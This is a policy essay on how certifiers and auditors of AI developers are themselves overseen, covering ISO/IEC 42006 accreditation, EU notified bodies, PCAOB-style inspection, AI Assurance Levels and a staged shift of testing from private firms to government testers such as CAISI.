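Suppose Marlpit advertises an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and Ruth, the pharmacist, wants to know why she should trust it. She can trace it upwards:

1. Marlpit runs a management system for its AI work.
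2. A certification body, such as BSI, audits that system and issues the certificate.
3. An accreditation body, such as UKAS, checks that the certification body is competent and impartial.
4. A government department recognises and monitors the accreditation body.
5. Accreditation bodies from other countries evaluate it too, so that each country can accept the others' certificates.

On 1 January 2026, a single international accreditation organisation, registered in New Zealand, replaced two older ones. According to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026), it runs one recognition arrangement, based on accreditation bodies evaluating each other.

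AI certificates are new to this system. In 2025 UKAS was close to finishing a pilot with seven certifiers and had 12 more applicants. Its assessors were watching audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. One of the seven was Schellman, whose chief executive had asked who audits the AI auditors. BSI (2025) announced in November that it was the first certifier to get UKAS accreditation for AI certificates, and UKAS has since opened the scheme to others.

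The UK government's *Conformity assessment and accreditation* explains that UKAS generally pays for its accreditation work with fees from its customers, so certifiers pay UKAS much as developers pay certifiers. This conflict of interest is milder, though, because an unhappy certifier can't easily leave. With a few exceptions, the British government recognises only UKAS's accreditation of organisations operating in Britain. The department responsible also monitors UKAS under a *Memorandum of Understanding* (Department for Business and Trade, 2023).

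Certifiers have more choice of accreditor internationally. By March 2026 BSI (2026) held American, British and Dutch accreditation for the same AI certificate. BSI probably wanted to reassure customers in each market, but a certifier that failed with one accreditor could also try another. Under mutual recognition, other countries would then accept the laxer accreditor's judgement. Accreditors evaluate one another, which should prevent this, but the big accounting firms also reviewed one another before Enron collapsed. Accreditors have a reason to be lenient with foreign counterparts because they will be evaluated in turn.

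### What an accreditor looks at

NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditor of certifiers, shows what the work involves. The certifier lists the document that meets each requirement, and the accreditor's assessors mark it "yes" or "no" and add comments. Most of the requirements come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. For example:

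- The people who decide whether to grant a certificate must not be the ones who did the audit.
- The certifier must examine its own sources of income and show that commercial pressure does not compromise its impartiality.
- It must audit each client at least once a year and repeat the full assessment every three years.
- It must suspend the certificate of a client that seriously or persistently fails to meet the standard, or that refuses the required audits.

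These rules are sensible, but they mostly concern how the certifier works, not whether its conclusions are right. Suppose Marlpit's certifier overlooked the forty contractors who can copy the model's weights. The accreditor might find a qualified auditor, enough hours, a signed report and a separate decision-maker. It would find the mistake only if someone checked Marlpit's access log again.

If the accreditor closely reviewed one in twenty of the certifier's audits and noticed this kind of fault one time in five, the chance of exposure would be 1%. In the earlier example, exposure would cost the assessor $20 million, so concealment would have an expected cost of only $200,000, compared with $2 million for honesty.

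The standard also gives clients a lot of notice. The certifier agrees on the audit dates with the client in advance and names the auditors, and the client can object to any of them. Certifiers can visit at short notice to investigate complaints or changes, but they have to tell clients beforehand in what circumstances they might do this. The French implant maker PIP used the advance notice it was given of audits to hide evidence.

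### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets extra rules for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). BSI presented it as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI is both Britain's national standards body and a certifier, so it sells copies of the standard and also has to meet it.

The strictest new rules concern advice. A certifier may not sell its ISO/IEC 42001 clients consulting on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". During an audit, it may point out room for improvement but may not recommend a specific solution. Marlpit's certifier could report that too many people had access to the weights, but it could not design the new access system.

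Other rules deal with competence and access. Every auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI, and the team together must be able to trace signs of a seriously harmful incident back to the part of the management system that failed. Before the audit, the client must declare any relevant information it will withhold as confidential, such as source code or records of how well its controls work. If the certifier cannot do an adequate audit without that information, it must refuse to start. But the certifier decides what counts as adequate, and it loses the audit fee if it refuses.

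The standard also requires certifiers to have insurance or something equivalent, with cover in proportion to their clients' revenue, but it does not specify the proportion. A strict accreditor could demand so much cover for certifying a frontier developer that only a large certifier could afford it, while a lenient one could accept a policy too small to compensate anybody.

There are several important omissions:

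- The client still chooses and pays the certifier.
- No rule limits how much of a certifier's income can come from one client, or how many years it can keep the same client.
- The audit report remains confidential unless the client agrees to release it or the law requires it.
- The certifier does not have to test a model.

The last omission is reasonable in a standard about management, and the certificate must carry a warning that it does not authorise labels on products. The conflict-of-interest rules also do not stop an auditor from using Marlpit's own model to read Marlpit's documents.

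### Notified bodies in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, member states can designate private certifiers as "notified bodies", which assess a few kinds of "high-risk" system. The Act lets developers assess most other high-risk systems themselves.

| System | Who assesses it before sale | When the high-risk duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Software that screens job applicants, marks exams or scores borrowers | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
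| Software that identifies people by their faces or other biometric features | The developer, if it has fully applied the official standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift | A notified body, if the law on that product requires one | 2 August 2028 |
| A general-purpose model like Marlpit's | Nobody; the AI Office can investigate it | The high-risk rules do not apply to the model itself |

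An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the duties from their original dates. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules on designating notified bodies have applied since August 2025.

New York City requires employers to get an independent audit of hiring software, while the EU lets the developer assess the same software, even though the EU generally regulates AI more strictly. For biometric systems that police or immigration authorities will use, however, the EU has a public authority take the place of the notified body (the independent certifier).

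To become a notified body, an organisation applies to an authority in its own country. It must show that it is competent, insured and independent of the developers it will assess and of their competitors. The requirement to be independent of competitors goes further than AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard. An accreditation certificate is useful evidence but not compulsory. The authority then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited and two months if it isn't.

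The authority can later restrict, suspend or withdraw a body's designation. The Commission can investigate doubts about a body's competence and step in if the member state does not act. Notified bodies must tell one another when they refuse or withdraw approval of a developer's quality system, which makes it harder for a rejected developer to find a more lenient body.

Designation has been slow. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that a week before the 2 August 2025 deadline, some countries had still not formally chosen the authorities that would apply the Act. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that such delays were holding up bodies that assess medical devices containing AI. Postponing the duties gives these bodies more time, but if too few are ready by 2028, governments will be tempted to approve weak applicants or postpone them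 again.

### Inspecting the audits themselves

The American system for financial auditors is more direct. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose inspectors review the files of finished audits and judge whether the evidence supports the auditor's opinion. They inspect firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. Firms have no say in which audits are reviewed. The inspectors choose most of them because something looks risky, such as complicated accounts, and pick some at random.

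In 2020 the inspectors found that the auditor had gathered too little evidence in 29% of the audits they reviewed. The figure rose to 46% in 2023 and fell to 39% in 2024, when it was 20% at the four largest American firms. Accounts can be accurate even if the auditor did too little work, and the inspectors deliberately look for audits that are likely to have problems, so the 2024 figure does not mean that two-fifths of American company accounts are unreliable.

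The PCAOB can fine firms, ban individuals and revoke the registration a firm needs to audit listed companies. Its largest fine, $25 million in 2024, was against KPMG's Dutch firm, where hundreds of staff had shared answers to training tests. Revoking the registration of one of the four largest firms would be much harder, because hundreds of companies would need a new auditor. If there were only three competent AI assessors, a regulator would find it similarly hard to disqualify one.

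Inspection seems to have improved audits, although the evidence is weaker than in Gujarat because nobody assigned inspections at random. Some foreign governments used to keep PCAOB inspectors out, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the 2002 reforms, and that these tended to be worse than the ones that stayed. In AI, which has so few assessors, the costs of inspection could drive out good assessors as well as bad ones.

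Auditors have also tried to cheat the inspectors. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG's American firm obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly through people it had hired from the PCAOB, and staff improved some of the files before the inspections. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined the firm $50 million in 2019. Limits on job moves should therefore cover the people who inspect assessors as well as the assessors.

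The table compares the three ways of checking private assessors.

| Question | UKAS | National authority in the EU | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it mainly examine? | The certifier's procedures and staff, and some audits in progress | The notified body's competence, independence and resources | Files of finished audits |
| Who pays for it? | Mostly the certifiers | Depends on the country | Mostly listed companies, through a compulsory fee |
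| What can the public see? | A list of accredited certifiers | A list of designated bodies | A report on each firm, without its clients' names |
| What is the strongest penalty? | Loss of accreditation | Loss of designation | Loss of registration, along with fines |

The PCAOB has the best funding arrangement, since the firms it inspects cannot reduce its income by complaining. Its reports are not fully public, because criticism of a firm's internal quality controls stays confidential if the firm fixes the problem within a year. It is also exposed to politics. The SEC, which appoints the board and approves its budget, removed the chair in 2021. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, though the Senate dropped that part.

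### An auditor of AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar body for AI. It would be a non-profit that sets standards for auditors, inspects their work, and fines them or revokes their accreditation after serious violations. A government would have the final say on its standards. As a private body, it could pay more than a government agency, which would help it hire people who might otherwise work for the developers.

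To keep the body from serving the industry, they suggest giving many board seats to people from outside both AI and auditing. The PCAOB has a stricter rule, which allows only two of its five members to be accountants. To keep any one government from controlling the body, several governments could appoint and remove board members. That would improve on the PCAOB, but it is hard to imagine the United States letting foreign governments dismiss the people who supervise audits of American companies.

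Their most useful idea is to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. This would show how often two competent teams reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, which nobody knows for frontier AI. If they often disagree, the problem may be the methods rather than the auditors' honesty. However, the developer would have to open its records twice, and the second auditor might compete with the first for business. The body would need some technical staff of its own to settle disagreements.

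The proposal also has to work in a tiny market. Six compulsory audits a year would not keep a full inspectorate busy, and its overhead could exceed the cost of the audits. Inspecting the auditors of chatbots, hiring tools and other common products would give it enough work to develop its methods.

Since legislation may take years, Brundage and colleagues also want companies, charities, investors and insurers to pay for public reports, at least every quarter, on the number and quality of AI audits. These reports could begin immediately, but if developers supplied most of the money, they would have the same conflict of interest as the audits.

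### Britain starts with the people

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government decided instead to start by building an AI assurance profession. It had considered three ways to raise the quality of assurance: certifying individual professionals, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting their firms.

Its main reason was that the other two need agreed standards, and few exist. Certifying a method of testing for bias, for instance, could suggest that experts agree on it when they don't. Certification can also be slow and expensive. In cybersecurity, approval under one well-known international scheme takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have decided it costs too much. An AI assurance firm might have changed its methods by the time it got the certificate.

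Assurance firms also said they struggled to find staff who understood machine learning, law and governance, and there was no clear route into the work. Existing qualifications were of uncertain quality, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them. In cybersecurity, Britain already had a national council that defines the skills different specialists need.

The government promised a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the necessary skills and work out what information assessors need from their clients. A scheme for certifying or registering professionals would come later, possibly beginning with auditors. The consortium now exists. BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs it, according to *One year on* (2026) by techUK, a trade association for technology companies. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step* adds that the national measurement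 laboratory and the UK AI Security Institute anchor its work on innovation and measurement. techUK leads the industry advisory group. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* describes much the same tasks as the roadmap.

Accreditation has moved faster than the government expected in its roadmap. UKAS accredited BSI as a certifier only two months after the government had called the market too immature to benefit fully from accreditation. In August 2026 it also accredited PECB (2026) to certify people who audit or set up AI management systems. That partly fills the gap in qualifications, but auditing a management system takes very different skills from breaking a model's safeguards.

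The government was probably right that accrediting firms against immature standards would give customers false confidence. But making auditing a profession does not solve the problem of who pays the auditors. Enron's auditors also belonged to a profession with a code of ethics. Membership protects auditors' independence only if the professional body can expel those who give in to a client and will defend those who refuse. Under a voluntary code, the body cannot force anyone out of the profession, because auditors who break the code can carry on working.

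### Inside the certifier

Outside inspectors see only a small part of a certifier's work, so its internal rules matter too. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to consult those with an interest in their impartiality, such as clients, regulators and consumer groups, without letting one interest dominate. A committee of outsiders is one way to do this, but the certifier can ignore its advice. A board on which most members have no ties to AI developers would be a stronger check, especially if the certifier could not dismiss its head of auditing without the board's consent.

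Funding is easier to fix. Certifiers already have to analyse their income for their accreditor. They could also publish the name of every client that provides more than a tenth of that income, and any investments that AI developers hold in them.

Complaints need more attention than they get. Suppose one of Marlpit's contractors tells the certifier that too many people can copy the weights. Under the standard, the certifier investigates, and someone who was not involved must make or review the decision. But the certifier then decides with Marlpit and the complainant how much to make public. If the complaint shows that the certifier missed something obvious, both Marlpit and the certifier will prefer to keep it private. Certifiers could be required to send a copy of every serious complaint to the accreditor, which has less to lose if the complaint is right.

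Published error rates would help customers most, but they are easy to misread. If government testers repeated 20 of a certifier's audits, chosen at random, and found a serious missed fault in two, its measured error rate would be 10%, but with so few audits the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. Such an estimate is still useful for a certifier that handles hundreds of chatbots. For one with two frontier developers as clients, a description of each missed fault and its cause would be more informative than a percentage.

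Removing a certifier's licence also harms its clients, which makes regulators reluctant to do it. The EU limits this harm by allowing properly issued certificates to remain valid for nine months after a notified body loses its designation, if the authorities see no danger and another notified body takes responsibility for the systems. A regulator could also use smaller penalties first, such as stopping a certifier from taking new clients or from assessing biological risks. It is more likely to use a penalty that doesn't leave much of the industry without an assessor.

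### Where the checking can stop

If a certifier must check Marlpit, an accreditor must check the certifier, and a government must check the accreditor, someone can always ask who checks the government. Adding another level raises the same question about that level, and it may add little protection if every level relies on the same evidence.

Ghanem and Al-Bander's model of AI auditors shows why. Suppose that a shared weakness makes all the checkers miss a fault with probability *s*. Otherwise, each of *k* checkers misses it independently with probability *m*. The chance that it gets past all of them is

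*s* + (1 − *s*)*mᵏ*

The model describes auditors that share software, but it also applies to people who all read the same misleading file. If *s* is 5% and *m* is 30%, one checker misses the fault about 34% of the time, two both miss it 14% of the time and three all miss it 8% of the time. Even a hundred checkers would all miss it at least 5% of the time. But if the three are joined by someone who has separate evidence and also misses 30% of faults, the chance that all four miss it is about 2%. One outsider who examines Marlpit's model or its access log directly therefore helps more than any number of extra people reading the certifier's paperwork.

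The outsider still has to know what the evidence covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a record can be impossible to alter and still be incomplete. In one set of web records they describe, 74 readings stopped at exactly the same size because the software had reached its limit. Marlpit's access log could likewise be genuine but leave out a backup server where most of the contractors have their accounts. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to include a statement of what it covers and what it leaves out.

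When reports are published, the chain of checkers can in practice end with people who have different reasons for checking and do not need anyone's permission. Because New York's hiring audits were public, both researchers and the state comptroller could find faults in them. These people could make mistakes too, but others could check their work.

Courts can also check certifiers from outside this chain. If Ruth sues, a judge can order Marlpit and its certifier to hand over emails and working papers that no accreditor would have seen. But lawsuits come only after someone has been harmed, and a settlement may keep the evidence secret. Outsiders can re-test a model earlier, once it is on sale. A university team, for example, can try the split requests itself, unless the developer suspends its account for doing so.

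None of this works well for the most dangerous tests. A government cannot publish the details of how it checked whether a model would help to build a biological weapon, and few universities could safely repeat the work. The final check on these tests has to come from a small number of people who have security clearance and answer to voters, such as the members of a legislative committee. They will need their own technical staff to judge the tests without relying on the testers.

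## Can responsibility shift between private and public bodies in stages?

Neither CAISI nor the private assessors have enough people to examine every frontier developer closely today. Many proposals therefore start with modest checks and deepen them over time. Authority over the checks can also shift, for example when a voluntary audit becomes compulsory or a government takes over a test from a private firm.

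### Four depths of audit

Brundage and colleagues describe the depth of an audit with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), ranging from AAL-1, where the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust, to AAL-4, where the auditor assumes the company may be lying. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the audit can detect | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
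|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks | Several versions of one system, through an interface; the model's raw reasoning; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out; gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Samples of logs, records of computing use, past decisions and incidents; staff from across the company | Carelessness; policies that staff ignore; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
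| AAL-3 (high) | Several years, without a break | All models, and any system, decision or member of staff the auditor asks for | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Everything above, plus the hardware, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including hidden models | Entirely new tricks; chips that someone sabotaged before delivery | Several million dollars a year |

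An AAL-1 audit of Marlpit would probably miss the forty contractors, because the auditor would read the access policy but not the access log. An AAL-2 auditor would find them if the log was in the sample. An AAL-3 auditor could demand the log even if Marlpit had not offered it. If Marlpit had deleted the contractors' entries, only an AAL-4 audit would be likely to expose the deletion.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 would be possible by the middle of the year. With quick investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies.

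The pilots described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) are probably the closest thing to AAL-2 so far. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. Depending on the task, assessors can see unfinished models, source code and training data, and talk to the researchers responsible.

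That is much more than AAL-1 access, but each assessor examines a narrow subject, and nobody audits the company as a whole. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but welcomes the pilot because OpenAI is running it voluntarily, and hopes it will lead to the promised access. OpenAI could make that more likely by publishing a date for the next expansion.

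### What AAL-3 and AAL-4 still need

An auditor at these levels has to know that the company has disclosed everything important. One method is compute accounting, which compares the computing power a company has with the work it reports. Suppose Marlpit owns 10,000 chips, which provide 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. If the auditor can verify what Marlpit did with 20 million of them, a secret training run could have used at most 1.6 million. The auditor can then judge whether that is enough to train a dangerous model. Compute accounting would not detect an employee carrying the weights out on a USB stick, so Brundage and colleagues also suggest paying whistleblowers for evidence of serious omissions.

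Auditors also have to confirm facts without learning secrets they don't need. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could let Marlpit prove something about its model without revealing the weights, but they still need too much computing to be practical for frontier models. A simpler approach is to vet the auditors thoroughly and divide the secrets among them.

Finally, auditors have to notice when their findings go out of date. A one-way data link could send a few agreed measurements out of a data centre without letting anyone send commands in. Auditors could also work permanently inside the company, as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants. A certificate would lapse automatically after a major change. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to start AAL-3 pilots with these simpler methods, although intensive vetting and permanent staff would be hard to extend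 to many companies.

Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 partly for checking a future agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Demand for such checks is growing. According to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP wants the government to use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. Neither country is likely to trust a firm hired by the other country's developers, so AAL-4 would probably need governments to take part, even if private auditors did much of the work.

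### Who should go first?

The signatories of the White House accord accepted that their voluntary steps might later become law: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord sets no date or condition for doing so.

Fathom favours starting with private verifiers under government licence, because it thinks governments lack the speed and expertise to regulate AI alone. Brundage and colleagues also rely mainly on private auditors, but they want governments to create early demand for audits by requiring them for the AI that governments buy, especially for health and defence. Legislators could learn from these contracts before deciding whether to make audits compulsory for everyone. But some developers sell nothing to governments, so purchasing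 rules would not reach them. *The Launch of AVERI* describes a think tank that plans to run early audit pilots but does not intend to become the industry's regular auditor.

The argument for starting with public bodies is that there are few companies to check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI proposal for assuming that a new private industry will do the assessments. Government assessors might be faster and more independent when there are only about five frontier developers. The government also has some experience, since CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST. But CAISI stopped publishing its assessments the following month. If it had been the only assessor, the public would have had no other source of findings.

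Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes building public and private oversight at the same time. The government would have the power to block dangerous models, while governments and industry would fund independent evaluators and set standards for them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking rules that protect its lead. That is a fair concern about how strict the rules are for small developers, but not a reason to delay training government testers.

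Building private and public testing capacity at the same time is the safest approach, because private firms can start work immediately while public testers learn enough to check them. It costs more at first, though, and a legislature could easily fund the private half and postpone the public one.

### A path in three stages

Existing proposals can form a path like the one below. It applies separately to each kind of risk, so the government could take over tests for biological risks while private firms still ran the hacking tests.

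| Stage | Who tests for dangerous abilities? | Who audits the company? | Depth | What triggers the next stage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary | CAISI and private evaluators, by agreement | Private auditors; compulsory only for some government suppliers | AAL-1, with AAL-2 pilots | Five qualified assessors, a serious incident or a fixed date, whichever comes first |
| 2. Compulsory | Licensed private assessors, while CAISI repeats a sample | Private auditors, every year | AAL-2 for the leading developers, with AAL-3 pilots | A dangerous new ability, a serious incident or too many faults missed by private testers |
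| 3. Divided | Government testers, with power to delay a release | Licensed private auditors | AAL-3 for the leading developers, once it is feasible | Annual review of which tests could return to private firms |

The second stage resembles the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Obernolte introduced in July. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own safety framework. For a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, a licensed IVO would also judge whether the framework was good enough. The third stage draws on Amodei for the government's power to block a model, and on Stein and colleagues for the division between public tests and private audits.

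Stein and colleagues also split an audit into designing the method, collecting the evidence and judging that evidence. A government could therefore take over the judging before it had enough staff to run the tests.

### Choosing the triggers

Making audits compulsory once there are enough assessors is sensible, because Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more audits than the market can supply encourages corner-cutting. But a developer could keep the number of assessors low by hiring their staff or buying the firms. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire reportedly declined. If audits became compulsory on a fixed date instead, developers could not delay the requirement by shrinking the market.

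A capability can also show that existing rules are too weak. Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws until its own Claude Mythos Preview disrupted cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reports that Amodei cited that experience when he called for mandatory outside tests. If a capability is to trigger stricter rules, someone other than the developer has to test for it, because the developer could delay those rules by testing its model gently.

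Incidents are easier for the public to understand, but they come after the harm has begun. They should also change what assessors examine. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Having CAISI run the same tests would not have helped.

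The most direct evidence that a public body should take over a kind of test is how often its testers find faults that private ones missed. Suppose CAISI repeats 20 private tests of one kind, chosen at random, and takes over that kind if the private firms missed a serious fault in three or more. If the firms miss serious faults in 5% of all their tests, CAISI would still take over about 8% of the time, by chance. If they miss serious faults in 25%, it would take over about 91% of the time. If CAISI repeated only six tests and took over after a single miss, the figures would be 26% and 82%, so it would much more often take over when it shouldn't and fail to take over when it should.

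These figures assume that CAISI catches every fault and that the misses are unrelated. But CAISI will sometimes miss a fault that a private firm found. If that happens often, CAISI is not ready to take over, so it should publish both the faults that only it found and those that only the private firms found.

### Temporary arrangements that never end

Once private firms have paying clients and trained staff, they will lobby to keep the work. Developers may support the firms because they will already know them and may prefer them to government inspectors. The firms can also truthfully argue that officials have less experience, because the firms will have done nearly all the tests.

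An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider an arrangement, but they may just renew it. Congress created the federal terrorism insurance programme in 2002 for three years and has repeatedly extended it. To make renewal less automatic, the law could require CAISI to publish its comparison with the private testers six months before the arrangement expires.

If the whole law lapses on its expiry date, a deadlocked Congress could end compulsory testing by doing nothing. Only the private firms' authority should expire. Developers would still have to undergo testing, which CAISI would take over. Private firms would then have to persuade legislators to renew their role and could not keep it by blocking a vote.

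### Keeping enough public testers

That default works only if CAISI can run the tests. A government that contracts all of them out may save money for several years and then find that nobody on its staff can recognize a bad report, much less replace the firm that wrote it. The FAA had a similar problem with the 737 MAX.

Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. Stein and colleagues estimate that each threat needs up to a dozen people, which gives a rough minimum. Covering hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research would take up to 48 testers, not counting managers or security staff. The testers should also run some complete tests themselves every year, since reading contractors' reports would not keep their skills current.

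A shortage of public testers can also weaken a law without anyone changing it. Under the OpenAI proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology criticises, CAISI would have to test each model before release, but the developer could release the model anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. Congress could therefore weaken the requirement by underfunding CAISI. A better rule might limit the model to a small number of customers until CAISI finished testing, with a second deadline so that officials could not delay full release forever.

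To take work back quickly, CAISI would also need the private firm's test methods and records, including records of tests that found nothing. Licences could require firms to hand these over when they lose the work. The FRONTIER Act's reasons for revoking a licence include new technology making an IVO's methods obsolete. If a new kind of model made every IVO's methods obsolete at once, the government would need its own testers immediately.

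The bill would also let an IVO keep its licence after a model fails if the IVO shows that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate repair, and that the developer did not make it. This gives the IVO a good reason to document the problems it finds.

### When models improve faster than the rules

The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write the main rules and developers at least a year to arrange their first compliance audits. That is quick for a new regulatory system but slow for AI. Officials would have to review the coverage thresholds only once every two years. If the tasks that AI agents can complete alone keep doubling in length every four months, as Trout and colleagues estimate, they will be 64 times longer after two years.

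The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 computing operations, the model would fall outside the law until Congress amended it. Officials should be able to move the thresholds in either direction.

They should also be able to skip a stage. If CAISI found that a model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon, it would make little sense to wait until five private firms had qualified. An emergency power could let CAISI take over the relevant tests at once and delay the release for 60 days, with a court or legislative committee deciding on any extension. Officials could misuse this power against a company they disliked, so CAISI should have to give the developer its evidence and publish as much of it as security allows.
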